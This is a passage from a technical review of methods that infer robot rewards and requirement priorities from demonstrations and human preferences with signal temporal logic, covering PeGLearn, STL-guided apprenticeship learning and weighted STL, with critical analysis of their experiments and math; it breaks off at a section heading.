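The last column assumes no scaling besides tanh. The speed margin is the distance to the nearer limit, so it is largest at 32.5 mph, which is not a good highway speed. The safe-distance formula requires a flag to be at most 0, and the flag is 0 when the car is safe and 1 when it is not. A driver who always keeps a safe distance therefore gets a margin of zero. Even if that driver cares most about safe distance, it can't rank above a requirement that the driver meets with a positive margin.

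In the graph that Puranic shows for one group of drives, safe distance nevertheless comes first, followed by speed and lane keeping. With these formulas, that order is possible only if the average margins for speed and lane keeping were negative, so the top "priority" was just the rule that the driver broke least.

### Tests with robots and human raters

Puranic and colleagues first tested whether an inferred graph works as well as one drawn by hand. On the small grids where the robot's moves fail 20% of the time, policies trained with the two kinds of graph reached the goal in 80% and 81% of 100 trials. For the simulated car that had to avoid a hazard, they reused the eight earlier demonstrations and found rewards that matched the positions of the goal and the hazard.

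The industrial robot was a harder case. It had to reach a goal while avoiding three obstacles, and the positions of the robot, the goal and the obstacles changed in every run. A reinforcement learning program provided 30 demonstrations from different stages of its training. Half of them failed because the robot hit an obstacle or ran out of time. The experimenters then trained new policies with two learning algorithms, using either the PeGLearn reward or one designed by an expert:

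| Learning algorithm | PeGLearn reward | Expert reward |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 79% | 81% |
| D4PG | 90% | 93% |

Each percentage comes from 100 trials, so differences of two or three points could easily be due to chance. The robot clearly did better than the demonstrations, of which only 50% succeeded. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the inferred priorities. Equal weights, or even a poor order, might have worked as well, because the formulas alone specify the goal, the obstacles and the time limit. The near-identical results on the grids are consistent with that possibility.

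For the driving test, one of the authors recorded 15 demonstration drives in CARLA, a realistic driving simulator, with a steering wheel and pedals. The drives formed three batches of five, each with its own driving style. The researchers recruited 150 people online, of whom 146 gave complete answers and passed an attention check. Each person watched one batch, rated every drive on the three requirements from 1 to 5, and then rated each requirement from 1 to 3 for the batch as a whole.

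The study measured disagreement as the proportion of the three requirements that two sources placed differently. It compared the human orders with those of PeGLearn, with random orders, and with a combination of two standard methods, k-means clustering and a support vector machine (SVM):

| Compared with human raters | Average disagreement |
|---|---|
| PeGLearn | 0.475 |
| random order | 0.660 |
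| k-means and SVM | 0.724 |

PeGLearn did significantly better than both alternatives (p < 0.001), but it still placed nearly half of the requirements differently from the raters. A random guess among three ratings is wrong two-thirds of the time, which matches the 0.660. The clustering method did worse than guessing, so outperforming it is weak evidence for PeGLearn.

The raters also judged what they saw on the road, which may not be what the driver cared about. Their ratings and PeGLearn's results were both based on performance, and their partial agreement suggests that margins capture some of what people notice about a drive. The driver could have written down an order of priorities before each batch, and comparing PeGLearn's results with that order would have tested the assumption about intentions directly.

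Human ratings can also replace the margins when a task is too hard to express as a formula. Puranic and colleagues used a dataset in which an expert surgeon had rated eight surgeons on robotic tasks such as knot tying. The six criteria, each rated from 1 to 5, included respect for tissue, flow of the operation and overall performance. Compared with surgeons of intermediate skill, the experts had higher ratings for overall performance than for respect for tissue. According to the paper, this may be because experts perform many operations in a row and so optimize performance and flow, while trainees focus more on tissue.

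A simpler explanation is that experts are better at some things than at others, or that the rater was stricter about tissue. A robot that treated the ratings as priorities would infer from the best surgeons' ratings that tissue matters less, which the surgeons almost certainly did not intend.

### Alternating between a reward and a policy

The methods so far infer a reward once and never revise it, so a poor set of demonstrations can limit everything that follows. In apprenticeship learning, a program infers a reward from demonstrations and uses it to train a policy. STL-guided apprenticeship learning, which Puranic and colleagues introduced in 2023, then adds the policy's own runs to the demonstrations, or replaces the demonstrations with them, and infers the reward again.

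The program keeps a set of runs called the frontier, which at first contains the demonstrations. Each cycle has four steps:

1. PeGLearn infers weights from the frontier, and the ranking method turns them into a reward.
2. The robot trains on this reward, with an additional objective described below.
3. The trained policy performs several new runs, called candidates.
4. If the candidates score better than the frontier, they enter it and weaker runs drop out.

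The process stops after a fixed number of cycles or when the frontier no longer improves.

The additional objective, called the performance-graph advantage, uses the graph of a single run. It adds up the margins and subtracts a penalty for the differences between them:

$$\mathrm{PGA} = \sum_{i} \rho_i \;-\; \lambda \sum_{i<j} |\rho_i - \rho_j|, \qquad 0 \le \lambda < 1.$$

Puranic and colleagues explain the penalty with two runs that have margins of [3, 0, 1] and [2, 1, 1]. Both sets of margins sum to 4, but the pairwise differences total 6 in the first run (3 + 2 + 1) and 2 in the second (1 + 1 + 0). With λ = 0.3, the first run scores 2.2 and the second 3.4, so the objective favors the more balanced run.

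Sorting the margins makes the trade-off easier to see. With three requirements, the objective equals

$$(1-2\lambda)\,\rho_{\text{largest}} + \rho_{\text{middle}} + (1+2\lambda)\,\rho_{\text{smallest}}.$$

The weakest requirement counts most, as with the minimum, but the others still contribute. This limits how much exaggerating one requirement can raise the score. At λ = 0.5, increasing the largest margin further does not change the score, and above 0.5 it lowers the score even if every other margin is unchanged. With $n$ requirements, this threshold is $\lambda = 1/(n-1)$.

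A second example in the paper shows why the limit matters. A run with margins of [−1, −1, −1] violates all three requirements but has no differences between its margins, while a run with [−1, 2, −1] meets one requirement and has differences totaling 6. The authors use this pair to argue that minimizing differences alone would favor the wrong run. Adding the sum of the margins doesn't always correct this. The combined scores are −3 and −6λ, so the objective still ranks the run that violates everything higher whenever λ is above 0.5. The robot experiments avoided this problem because they used λ = 0.9 only with two requirements and 0.3 or 0.5 with three.

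For the grid example with λ = 0.5, C scores 1.4, A scores 0.4 and D scores −1.4. The collision now puts D clearly last, whereas PeGLearn's weights had almost hidden it. The two halves of the method conflict, because PeGLearn gives the most weight to the requirement with the largest margin and the additional objective gives the most to the one with the smallest.

The balance also depends on the scales. With ranges of 10 m and 40 s, a meter of spare clearance counts as much in the objective as four spare seconds, regardless of what the demonstrators did.

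### The improvement argument

Puranic and colleagues also argue that the frontier gets better with every update. Suppose the average score of the frontier is $F$ and that of the candidates is $F + k$, with $k > 0$. Merging the two sets gives an average somewhat above $F$. The program then removes the runs that score no higher than $F$, which can only raise the average further. If there are $f$ frontier runs and $c$ candidates, and the program removes $l$ runs, the new average is at least

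$$F + \frac{c\,k}{f + c - l}.$$

For example, a frontier with scores of 1, 2 and 3 averages 2, and candidates with scores of 2, 3 and 4 average 3. Keeping only the runs that score above 2 leaves scores of 3, 3 and 4. Their average is 3.33, above the guaranteed value of 3.

The algebra is correct, but it assumes that the candidates are already better. Whether training produces better candidates depends on the learning algorithm and on how thoroughly the robot explores. The paper assumes that the robot explores enough to cover the possible states, which the theory guarantees only with unlimited time. The averages can also rise by luck. In most of the robot experiments, the frontier and the candidate set held only five runs each, and the target changed from run to run, so a policy could look better because its five targets were easy.

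### Robot experiments with five demonstrations

All the robot experiments took place in simulation and started from five demonstrations per task. In two reaching tasks, one for a robot arm and one for a surgical robot approaching a needle, the trained policies succeeded in over 99% of the tests. Puranic adds two tasks with hazards, one for a mobile robot that had to cross a field of them and one for an arm on a mobile base that had to close a drawer. The mobile robot reached its goal in 98% of the tests. In three of the tasks, the reported demonstrations included failures:

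| Task | Successful demonstrations | Training steps | Test success |
|---|---|---|---|
| place a cube | 4 of 5 | 10 million | 96% |
| open a door | 3 of 5 | 5 million | 100% |
| close a drawer | 4 of 5 | 10 million | 100% |

Each test result covers 100 runs with new random settings. The policies clearly outperformed the demonstrations. In the cube task, the robot found an efficient shortcut, pushing the cube across the table when the target was on the surface and picking it up only when the target was in the air.

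The policies were less safe than their success rates suggest. The average hazard cost was about 28% for the mobile robot and 19% for the drawer task. Puranic notes that some random layouts may leave no hazard-free route, and that policies trained with expert-designed rewards performed similarly. The formula may also have weakened the penalty. It requires the cost to stay below 1. Entering a hazard gives a cost of exactly 1, so the margin is 0, which counts as satisfying the requirement.

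Puranic and colleagues emphasize how few demonstrations they needed. They list other methods as using 50 demonstrations on the arm-reaching task, 100 on the needle task, and between 16 and 100 for placing the cube and opening the door. The counts for reaching come from other researchers' papers, and fewer demonstrations might have been enough. For the cube and the door, the training conditions were identical, according to the thesis. OPIRL, a competing method, solved both tasks with between 4 and 16 demonstrations, although its results on the door varied more with 4. The summary table lists only 16 for OPIRL.

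In the comparison on the FrozenLake game, MCE-IRL needed 50 demonstrations on the small map and 300 on the large one. That was less than half as many as in Puranic's earlier experiments, which shows how much demonstration counts can vary. As in those experiments, MCE-IRL did not have the formulas.

The experiments needed resources besides demonstrations. The five million steps for the door equal 10,000 full-length attempts. To produce the demonstrations, the experimenters trained a program on a detailed reward written by an expert, although avoiding such a reward is one of the main reasons to use the method.

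### What the demonstrations still contribute

The improvement argument assumes that the formulas describe the task accurately and that at least one demonstration satisfies all of them. A program can check the second assumption by computing the margins, but it can't check the first, because every part of the method uses the same formulas. For instance, the cube requirement is met whenever the cube ends up at the target in time. Pushing the cube is a clever solution if that is all the user wants, but a mistake if the cube would scratch the table.

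Small errors in a formula also matter. The 2023 paper prints the threshold for reaching the door handle as 0.2 but describes it as 2 cm, while the thesis gives 0.02. The two versions also differ on whether the door task has two requirements or three. These may only be slips in the write-up, but if a robot were trained on the wrong number, there would be no demonstration-based check to catch the error.

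Requiring only one satisfactory demonstration is a weak condition for learning priorities. It guarantees that the task is possible, but the good run may have little influence because PeGLearn counts every demonstration equally. For example, one careful run and four like D's would give clearance an average margin of −0.6, even if the careful run had the full margin of 1.

The priorities PeGLearn infers tend to even out over the cycles, even when they are correct. The best possible run has the maximum margin on every requirement, so its graph has no arrows and all the weights are equal. In FrozenLake, the weights started uneven and converged to one-third each, and in the needle task they also ended up equal. Puranic and colleagues present this as the desired result, which makes sense when all the requirements can reach their maximum together. When requirements conflict, however, a demonstration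 might show which one to sacrifice. PeGLearn infers the demonstrator's priorities from uneven margins, but the additional objective then aims to remove that unevenness.

A person who drives slowly for comfort and one who drives fast to save time would therefore give their robots different initial rewards. The objective would then push both robots toward the same balance, regardless of the drivers' preferences, which are the only information the formulas lacked.

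The demonstrations themselves can drop out even sooner. In most of the tasks, better candidates replaced the whole frontier instead of merging with it. After the first replacement, the program inferred its reward entirely from the robot's own runs. In the cube task, a cycle lasted two million steps, so the demonstrations could drop out after a fifth of the training. In the door task, the program merged the two sets and kept up to 20 runs, so a good demonstration could stay until enough better runs displaced it.

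The additional objective does not use the demonstrations. It can score any run from the formulas, including the first random attempt. The reaching and cube tasks also used hindsight experience replay, which treats the place where a failed attempt ended as if it had been the goal, so that the robot can learn from failures. Either the additional objective or hindsight experience replay could account for much of the success.

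The door result, 100% success after training on five demonstrations that included two failures, therefore shows that the robot can recover from a poor start, but not that the method extracts the useful part of a poor demonstration. To test this, an experimenter would have to train the robot with the same formulas and objective, first without demonstrations and then with sets containing more and more failures. If the robot did equally well in every case, it would tolerate poor demonstrations only because demonstrations had no effect on its performance. The tests would also have to include human failures, because people may repeat the same mistake in every run, and the robot demonstrations in these experiments all came from trained programs.

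## Learning the weights of weighted signal temporal logic

Weighted STL keeps the minimum and maximum and puts the weights inside them, whereas PeGLearn and the ranking method add up weighted margins. *Specifying User Preferences Using Weighted Signal Temporal Logic* (Mehdipour, Vasile and Belta, 2020) introduced weighted STL for users who already know which requirements matter more to them. Later work learns the weights from people's choices, and one paper also proposes learning them from demonstrations.

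### Two versions of the weighted score

A weighted formula has a positive number for each part of an "and" or "or", and for each moment in the interval of an "always" or "eventually". Mehdipour and colleagues accept any rule for combining weights with margins as long as the score keeps the right sign. In their weighted version of the standard score, they first divide the weights by their total, which gives shares $\bar w_i$. The score for "and" is then

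$$\min_i\, m_i\,\rho_i, \qquad m_i = \begin{cases} 1-\bar w_i & \text{if } \rho_i > 0,\\ \bar w_i & \text{if } \rho_i < 0.\end{cases}$$

In one of their examples, a signal must stay above 1 (weight 4) and below 3 (weight 2). If it meets both limits by 0.25, the products are 0.083 and 0.167. If it misses both by 0.25, the products are −0.167 and −0.083. In both cases the minimum comes from the first requirement, which has the larger weight, so to raise the score, a planner has to improve that requirement first.

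Karagulle and colleagues use a simpler form when they learn weights. For "and" the score is $\min(w_1\rho_1, w_2\rho_2)$, and for "or" it is the maximum of the same products. With weights of 4 and 2 and two margins of 0.25, the products are 1 and 0.5, so the less important requirement now sets the score. The table shows which of two equal margins does so in each version:

| Operator and version | Both satisfied | Both violated |
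|---|---|---|
| "and", Mehdipour and colleagues | larger weight | larger weight |
| "and", simple product | smaller weight | larger weight |
| "or", Mehdipour and colleagues | larger weight | larger weight |
| "or", simple product | larger weight | smaller weight |

In the product form, a large weight can mean either high or low importance. Karagulle and colleagues acknowledge that a weight's size is hard to interpret and recommend comparing the weighted scores instead.

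With exactly two satisfied requirements, the two versions differ only in which requirement gets which weight, because $1-\bar w_1$ equals $\bar w_2$. With more requirements, the versions differ more, because the weights have less effect on the multipliers in the first version. If one requirement out of ten has twice the weight of the others, its multiplier in the first version is 9/11 and theirs is 10/11, a difference of only 10%. Doubling the weight of one moment out of 100 in an "always" changes its multiplier by 1%.

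When all the weights are equal, the first version also multiplies a satisfied margin by 0.99 for an "always" over 100 samples, but by 0.01 for an "eventually" of the same length. If a formula joins "always keep clear" and "eventually reach the goal", the goal will therefore determine the score nearly every time, although nobody gave it priority. The product form avoids this because it gives the ordinary robustness score when all weights equal one.

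In the running example, "eventually, within 20 s, the robot is at the goal" gave no credit for arriving early. Weights on individual moments can make an earlier arrival score higher if they fall over time. Mehdipour and colleagues compare three signals that all have a standard score of 1 and an AGM score of 0.375. When the weights halve at every step, the earliest signal gets a weighted AGM score of 0.666, and the other two get 0.300 and 0.133.

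The weights matter most when no trajectory can meet every requirement. In another of their examples, a car on a two-lane road must reach a target, stay in its lane and avoid a blocked area that lies across the lane. The car has to either leave its lane or enter the blocked area. If avoiding the blocked area has the larger weight, leaving the lane gets the higher (less negative) score.

### What the sign guarantee covers

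Karagulle and colleagues prove, one operator at a time, that the product form has the correct sign. Multiplying a margin by a positive number doesn't change its sign, and the minimum and maximum then work as they do in ordinary STL. Every trajectory that satisfies the formula therefore scores above every trajectory that violates it, whatever the weights.

This protects a learner from unsafe preferences. Some drivers would rather roll slowly past a stop sign than stop completely, as the law requires. No choice of weights can reproduce that preference, so the learner treats such an answer as an error and fits the other answers as well as it can.

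However, the guarantee applies to the whole formula, so it guarantees safety only if the formula contains only safety requirements. Suppose the formula requires both the 1 m clearance and the 20 s deadline. One driver keeps a spare meter of clearance but arrives a second late, and another arrives on time but comes 0.1 m too close to the obstacle. With equal weights they score −1 and −0.1, so the unsafe drive ranks higher. Clearance would need more than ten times the weight of the deadline to reverse this. The formula must therefore leave out soft requirements or set their limits so loosely that every acceptable drive meets them.

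Sensor noise is the other difficulty, since it can push the score of a safe but narrow drive like A's slightly below zero. No weights can then rank A above B or C, so only two of the six possible orders remain. If a user sensibly prefers A's drive to C's, which was also safe, the learner can't use that answer. Any correction therefore has to come before the weights are learned.

Exact equalities make the problem worse. The stop-sign rule requires a speed of zero, and an equality can never have a positive margin, so every lawful stop scores zero and weights can't distinguish between them. Karagulle and colleagues replace the speed with a signal that is $+\infty$ when the car is stationary and $-\infty$ otherwise. This works in a simulator, but a real speed sensor rarely reads exactly zero, so without some tolerance nearly every stop would score $-\infty$.

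### Learning from choices between drives

The simplest data for learning weights are pairs of trajectories in which someone has marked the better one. The learner looks for weights that give the preferred trajectory the higher score in as many pairs as possible. Karagulle and colleagues show that searching between 0 and 1 is enough, because multiplying all the outermost weights by the same positive number doesn't change how the trajectories are ordered.

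The number of correctly ordered pairs changes in jumps, so it has no useful gradient. The first of two approaches to this problem draws 1,000 random sets of weights and keeps the best, also requiring that the scores in each pair differ by more than 5% of the full range of scores. The second replaces the minimum, the maximum and the count with smooth approximations and follows the gradient.

They tested both with eight participants aged 25 to 35 in each of two simulated situations, a stop sign and a pedestrian crossing. For each situation they generated 100 lawful drives and arranged them in 50 pairs that were different enough for a person to notice. Each participant chose a drive from every pair. The experimenters then split each person's answers at random ten times, into 35 pairs for training and 15 for testing. They compared the results with the Bradley–Terry baseline described earlier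 and a support vector machine (SVM) that used the same features:

| Method | Stop sign, training | Stop sign, test | Crossing, training | Crossing, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| weighted STL, random sampling | 81.2% | 77.0% | 91.5% | 91.4% |
| weighted STL, gradient | 80.2% | 72.4% | – | – |
| Bradley–Terry | 82.7% | 75.7% | 88.4% | 88.4% |
| SVM | 78.9% | 76.7% | 88.3% | 88.7% |

At the stop sign, the test results of random sampling and the two baselines are too close to rank. At the crossing, weighted STL was about three points ahead, but this may be chance, with only eight people and 15 test pairs per split. The gradient method did worst on the test pairs, even though its figures came from the best of eleven starting points. It was also too slow to use on the crossing, where the formula is more complicated.

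The weighted method therefore lost no accuracy by using only scores consistent with the traffic rules. This restriction matters when a pair contains an unlawful drive. In the safety test described earlier, the SVM at first picked the lawful drive in only 31% of such pairs, even fewer than the Bradley–Terry model. It reached 100% once its training data included some of these pairs, but it is not guaranteed to do so for other pairs.

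### From products to a linear program

Neither random sampling nor gradient descent guarantees the best weights. An exact search is difficult because the weights multiply one another. If an "and" sits inside an "always", each margin $\rho$ is multiplied by the weight $w_1$ of its part of the "and" and by the weight $w_2$ of its moment in time. In *Safe and Optimal Learning from Preferences via Weighted Temporal Logic*, Karagulle and colleagues remove the products by taking logarithms, which turn $w_1 w_2 \rho$ into $\log w_1 + \log w_2 + \log\rho$.

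Logarithms are defined only for positive numbers, but even a good trajectory usually has some negative margins. The paper handles these with a step called structural pruning. If the score of the whole formula is positive, any part with a zero or negative score must have been passed over for a positive one in some maximum. The same would happen with any other positive weights, so the program can delete that part. If the whole score is negative, the program deletes the positive parts for the same reason and works with absolute values.

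One of their examples requires that a signal be between 0 and 5 at some time from step 3 to step 5. At those steps the signal is −1, 4 and 2. The smaller of the distances to the two limits is −1 at step 3, 1 at step 4 and 2 at step 5, so the score is 2 and the program deletes step 3. Writing $v$ for the logarithm of a weight, the log of the weighted score is

$$\max\big\{v_4 + \min(v_a + \log 4,\; v_b + \log 1),\;\; v_5 + \min(v_a + \log 2,\; v_b + \log 3)\big\},$$

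where $a$ is the lower limit and $b$ the upper one. Everything inside is now a sum of unknowns and known constants.

The remaining choices, such as which part is smallest and whether a pair is in the right order, become variables that are either 0 or 1. The result is a mixed-integer linear program, which commercial solvers can solve to provable optimality given enough time. Because the logarithm preserves order, taking it doesn't change which weights put the most pairs in the right order. The program represents a ranking of $n$ trajectories as its $n(n-1)/2$ pairs.

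In a small test, Karagulle and colleagues simulated a robot that had to visit one of two regions within 10 seconds and reach a third within the next 10, without entering a forbidden square. They generated ten trajectories from random weights, arranged them in five pairs and made up a preference for each pair. They then made a second set with one preference reversed and a third with all of them reversed. The planner produced a different path with the weights learned from each set. They present this as evidence that the method responds to small changes in preference. It also means that, with only five pairs, one careless answer can change the robot's path.

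### Ranking Formula 1 drivers

For a test on real data, they learned to predict the final order of the Formula 1 race at Monza. They trained on the 2021, 2022 and 2024 races and tested on 2025, leaving out 2023 because a false start had shortened that race. The formula combines five requirements, on the share of laps completed, the starting position, the gap to the car in front, the lap times and the pit stops. Several limits are very loose. For example, the starting position only has to be 20th or better, which is true of every car. The ranking therefore depends on the margins by which cars meet the limits, and the guarantee about safe and unsafe behavior matters little.

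The solver began with the best of 10,000 random sets of weights and had four hours to improve on it. For comparison, the authors repeated the random sampling 1,000 times and averaged the results. The figures are the percentages of pairs of cars in the correct order:

| Lap times in formula | Non-finishers | Sampling, training | Sampling, test | Linear program, training | Linear program, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
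| yes | excluded | 86.7% | 82.5% | 92.9% | 81.7% |
| yes | included | 81.2% | 78.8% | 85.3% | 85.3% |
| no | excluded | 86.7% | 82.5% | 93.9% | 81.7% |
| no | included | 81.3% | 78.9% | 90.2% | 64.7% |

The linear program always did better on the training races, as it is designed to. On the 2025 race, it did slightly worse than the average random sample when non-finishers were excluded and 6.5 points better when they were included. But the random samples in the latter case had a standard deviation of 10.4 points, so many of them must have done just as well. One race is also a small test, since the cars' results all depend on the same events.

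In the last row, which leaves out lap times, the program raised its training accuracy to 90.2% but ordered only 64.7% of the test pairs correctly. Guessing would give about 50%. Random sampling with the same formula stayed near 79%. Four of the five requirements have a separate weight for each of the 53 laps, so the full formula has over 200 weights, while three races provide fewer than 600 pairs. A thorough search over that many weights can fit chance events in particular races. Karagulle and colleagues suggest a stronger penalty on the weights or a more representative formula.

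They also use the learned weights to rank the requirements by importance. When the data excluded cars that did not finish, starting position ranked first and completed laps last. When those cars were included, lap times ranked first, completed laps second and starting position third. Some of this change makes sense, because completed laps distinguish a retired car from one that finished. But a team looking for strategy advice would get different answers depending on which cars were in the data. A simple comparison would also have helped, such as predicting that the cars finish in their starting order.

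The formula can rank the cars before the race is over. With non-finishers excluded, its accuracy was more than 85% after fifteen laps, higher than over the complete race. The later laps seem to have added little information that helped the formula rank the cars.

### Demonstrations without comparisons

For demonstrations, Karagulle and colleagues propose maximizing the sum of the weighted scores. As explained earlier, this can leave all the weights at their upper limit if every demonstration satisfies the formula. The weights are then equal, and a planner that uses them behaves as it would without any demonstrations. If the demonstrations violate the formula, raising a weight can only lower their negative scores, so the best weights are at the lower limit.

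The optional regularization term, which depends on the overall size of the weights, helps only partly when used as a penalty. For example, a single demonstration might have a safety margin of 0.2 and a time margin of 0.6, both on a common scale, with λ times the sum of the weights subtracted from its score. If the weights have an upper limit of 1 and λ is below 0.15, the best weights are 1 for safety and 1/3 for time. If λ is above 0.15, both drop to the lower limit. The drop is sudden because doubling the weights doubles both the score and the penalty. Penalizing the square of the weights would avoid this.

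Another remedy is to require that the weights sum to one. The learner then maximizes

$$\min\big(0.2\,w,\; 0.6\,(1-w)\big),$$

where $w$ is the weight on safety. The first term rises with $w$ and the second falls, so the best value is where they meet, at $w = 0.75$. Safety gets 0.75 and time 0.25. A performance graph for the same demonstration gives safety 0.27 and time 0.73.

Much of the apparent disagreement between the two results about the demonstrator is a matter of convention. In the product form, a small weight makes a satisfied requirement more likely to set the score, so the weight of 0.25 on time means that time is the more important requirement. With the version of Mehdipour and colleagues, the best weights would be 0.25 for safety and 0.75 for time, close to those of the performance graph. Both approaches treat the requirement with the larger margin as the more important.

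They still lead a planner to different behavior. Suppose that the robot can exchange safety margin for time margin one for one, with a total of 0.8, as in the demonstration, and that the safety margin must not fall below zero:

| What the planner maximizes | Safety margin | Time margin |
|---|---|---|
| weighted minimum with 0.75 and 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| weighted sum with 0.27 and 0.73 | 0 | 0.80 |
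| minimum with equal weights | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| weighted minimum with 0.27 and 0.73 | 0.58 | 0.22 |

The weighted minimum reproduces the demonstration because it is highest when the margins are in the demonstrated ratio of 1 to 3. The weighted sum puts all the margin into the requirement with the larger weight and would become unsafe without the limit at zero. In the last row, a designer has used weights from a performance graph in a weighted STL formula, and the planner does roughly the reverse of what the demonstrator did.

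Copying the ratio between margins also copies any exaggeration in it. If a better robot had a total margin of 1.6 to divide, the weighted minimum would split it into 0.4 and 1.2, keeping the same ratio even if the demonstrator had no use for more than 0.6 of spare time.

With two requirements and several demonstrations, maximizing the sum normally copies one demonstrator's trade-off instead of averaging over all of them. This is because the sum is made up of straight segments that meet only where one demonstrator's two weighted margins are equal, and its highest point is normally at one of those places. For A, B and C, with margins in meters and seconds, the best weight on clearance is 1/3, where C's weighted margins are equal, and A and B have no influence on it. The choice of demonstrator also depends on the units, since the best weights fit B in feet and A in centimeters.

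The linear program doesn't extend directly to this objective, so an exact solution would need a different formulation. Taking logarithms preserves the order of two scores, which is enough for pairs and rankings, but the weights that maximize a sum of scores may not maximize the sum of their logarithms. For two demonstrations with margins of (1, 9) and (6, 2), a first weight of 0.25 maximizes the sum of scores, while 0.5 maximizes the sum of their logarithms.

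### Why scale and β can't be separated

Multiplying all the outermost weights by a positive number α multiplies the score by α. This is harmless when only the order matters. It causes trouble once the score goes into a model of choice, because the Bradley–Terry probability depends on

$$\beta\,\big(r_{\alpha w}(\xi_1) - r_{\alpha w}(\xi_2)\big) = \alpha\beta\,\big(r_w(\xi_1) - r_w(\xi_2)\big),$$

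where $r_w$ is the weighted score. Doubling the weights has the same effect as doubling β. No number of answers can show whether a person has large weights and chooses erratically or has small weights and chooses carefully.

Karagulle and colleagues encountered this problem in their driving-simulator study, where they chose among a finite set of random weights. Suppose two candidates have the same proportions, but one is ten times as large, and the scores of two drives differ by 0.1 under the smaller one. Both candidates rank every pair of drives identically, but the smaller predicts that a person will choose the better drive with 52% probability, and the larger with 73%. After ten answers that all agree with the ranking, the larger candidate is about 27 times as probable as the smaller, although the answers give no information about which requirement matters more. To control this effect,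 Karagulle and colleagues scale up the outermost weights until the smallest score difference reaches a chosen level, which they use to set how decisive the modeled person is.

A common scale, such as weights that sum to one, removes the ambiguity for one person, but comparisons of β between people still depend on which scale is chosen. Suppose one person's weights are in the ratio 3 to 1 and another's are equal. If their β values are 1 and 1.2 when the weights sum to one, they become 0.75 and 0.6 when the largest weight is set to one instead. The second person seems more consistent than the first on one scale and less consistent on the other. A separate β for each demonstrator would have this problem even with unlimited data, unless everyone shared the same weights.

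In a nested formula, individual weights are ambiguous too. In an example from Karagulle and colleagues, an "and" with weights 1 and 2 sits inside an "eventually" with weights 1.5, 0.3, 3 and 1.2. Halving the inner weights and doubling the outer ones leaves every score the same. The score depends only on the product of the weights along each path through the formula, so one cannot infer importance from an inner weight alone.

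### Which rankings a formula can produce

All these methods assume that some choice of weights can represent what a person prefers. That isn't always so. With the clearance and time margins of A, B and C, the weighted minimum can produce four of the six possible orders:

| Weight on time ÷ weight on clearance | Order |
|---|---|
| below 0.03 | A, B, C |
| 0.03 to 0.13 | B, A, C |
| 0.13 to 0.67 | B, C, A |
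| above 0.67 | C, B, A |

B never comes last, because its drive is a compromise between the other two and a weighted minimum can't rank a compromise below both extremes. Some people might well rank B last, such as a passenger who likes either a brisk ride or a very cautious one but dislikes anything in between, and no amount of data would let this formula fit their preferences.

In *Expressive Power of WSTL Formulas for Learning to Rank*, Karagulle, Cardona and colleagues (2026) study the limitation in general. They call a formula rank-realizable over a set of signals if its weights can be chosen to produce any ranking of the set. A formula's rank-capacity is the size of the largest set over which it is rank-realizable.

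Their first example is the formula "$x \ge 0$ and $y \ge 0$" with four signals, whose margins are (8, 1/8), (2, 1/2), (1/2, 2) and (1/8, 8). They report that the formula can produce 7 of the 24 possible rankings, but a direct calculation gives 6. Their list includes two impossible rankings and omits a possible one. One of the impossible rankings is 3, 2, 1, 4, since signal 3 ranks above signal 2 only if $w_1 > w_2$, and signal 1 ranks above signal 4 only if $w_1 < w_2$. This formula can produce at most seven rankings of any four signals, because each of the six pairs changes order at most once as the ratio of the weights grows. The error doesn't affect their point that most rankings are impossible.

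Writing the same formula twice, joined by "or", has no effect on its meaning but adds weights. The score becomes

$$\max\big\{w_1\min(w_3x, w_4y),\; w_2\min(w_5x, w_6y)\big\},$$

and this formula can produce all 24 rankings. To see how, set $w_1 = w_2 = 1$ and the other four weights to $8\delta_1$, $\delta_2/2$, $\delta_3/2$ and $8\delta_4$. If every δ lies between 1/4 and 1, the four signals score exactly $\delta_4$, $\delta_3$, $\delta_2$ and $\delta_1$. Each signal has a weight of its own, so any order is possible.

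Joining the two copies with "and" adds just as many weights but doesn't let the formula express anything new. The minimum of two minimums is still a minimum of one multiple of $x$ and one multiple of $y$, as in the original formula. The number of weights is therefore a poor guide to what a formula can express.

To test larger formulas, Karagulle and colleagues use the same idea of one weight per signal. They use another mixed-integer linear program to search for weights that give every signal a score of exactly 1, with each score coming from a different combination of predicate and moment. If such weights exist, slightly changing one of them changes one signal's score and no others, so every ranking is possible. The test can confirm that a formula is rank-realizable but can't show that it isn't, because the formula might produce every ranking in some other way. Checking the rankings one by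 one would settle the question, but twelve signals have about 479 million possible rankings.

They applied the test to twelve trajectories for the robot task described earlier, with two alternative regions, a final region and a forbidden square. The program found no solution. They expected this because several of the trajectories were nearly identical, and near-identical paths are hard to rank far apart. When the signals were also variables in the program, it found a set of 45 that the formula can rank in every order. That was the largest number they tried that finished within an hour, so the true capacity may be higher. But those signals don't have to obey the robot's dynamics, and a real robot may be able to produce far fewer that can be ranked in every order.

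They also compared other formulas with the same true-or-false meaning. For "always, $s^1 \ge 0$ or $s^2 \ge 0$" over the interval from 0 to 3, the program could confirm a capacity of 6. Two copies raised this to 12 and four copies to 24, whether or not "and" was among the connectives. Without the "always", joining two copies with "or" left the capacity at 2, while joining them with "and" raised it to 4. The paper gives no general rule yet for when repetition helps.

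Higher capacity has drawbacks for learning about people. The new weights in a repeated formula have no obvious meaning, since both copies state the same requirement. A formula that can produce every ranking will also fit rankings that contain mistakes. And because the test relies on small differences in score, the Bradley–Terry model may put every choice in a correct ranking close to 50%. The restricted formula at least allows a check, because it can't rank B last. If a person consistently does, the experimenter knows that clearance and arrival time, combined by a minimum, don't account for what that person wants.

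## When a large margin misleads the learner

Whether a method uses margins to rank recordings, order requirements or choose weights, it usually treats a larger margin as a sign that the demonstrator cared more. C's wide detour therefore has a strong influence on the robot, although C could have had at least four reasons for it, each of which calls for different behavior:

| Why C kept 4 m away | What the robot should do |
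|---|---|
| C likes to stay well clear of obstacles | keep about 4 m |
| C steers imprecisely and left room for mistakes | keep 1 m plus an allowance for its own errors |
| C exaggerated so that the robot would notice the obstacle | keep the distance C keeps in ordinary driving |
| the easiest route happened to pass 4 m away | learn nothing about clearance from C |

A program computes robustness from the recording and the formula alone, so four people who drive the same path for these four reasons get the same score.

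The second reason can even make a large margin a sign of poor skill. Suppose A and C both accept a 1% chance of breaking the 1 m limit, and their closest approach is normally distributed around the distance they aim for. A margin of 2.33 standard deviations gives that risk. If the recorded margins are the ones they aimed for, A's 0.2 m implies a standard deviation of 9 cm and C's 3 m implies 1.3 m. C is then as cautious as A but steers much worse. A robot with a standard deviation of 5 cm could aim for a distance of 1.12 m and take the same risk. Repeated runs would reveal the difference between A and C, since C's closest approach would vary by more than a meter.

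C's late arrival suggests that the wide path added time, which would rule out the last reason. That inference holds only if C started from the same place as A and drove at a similar speed.

### How people change their behavior when they teach

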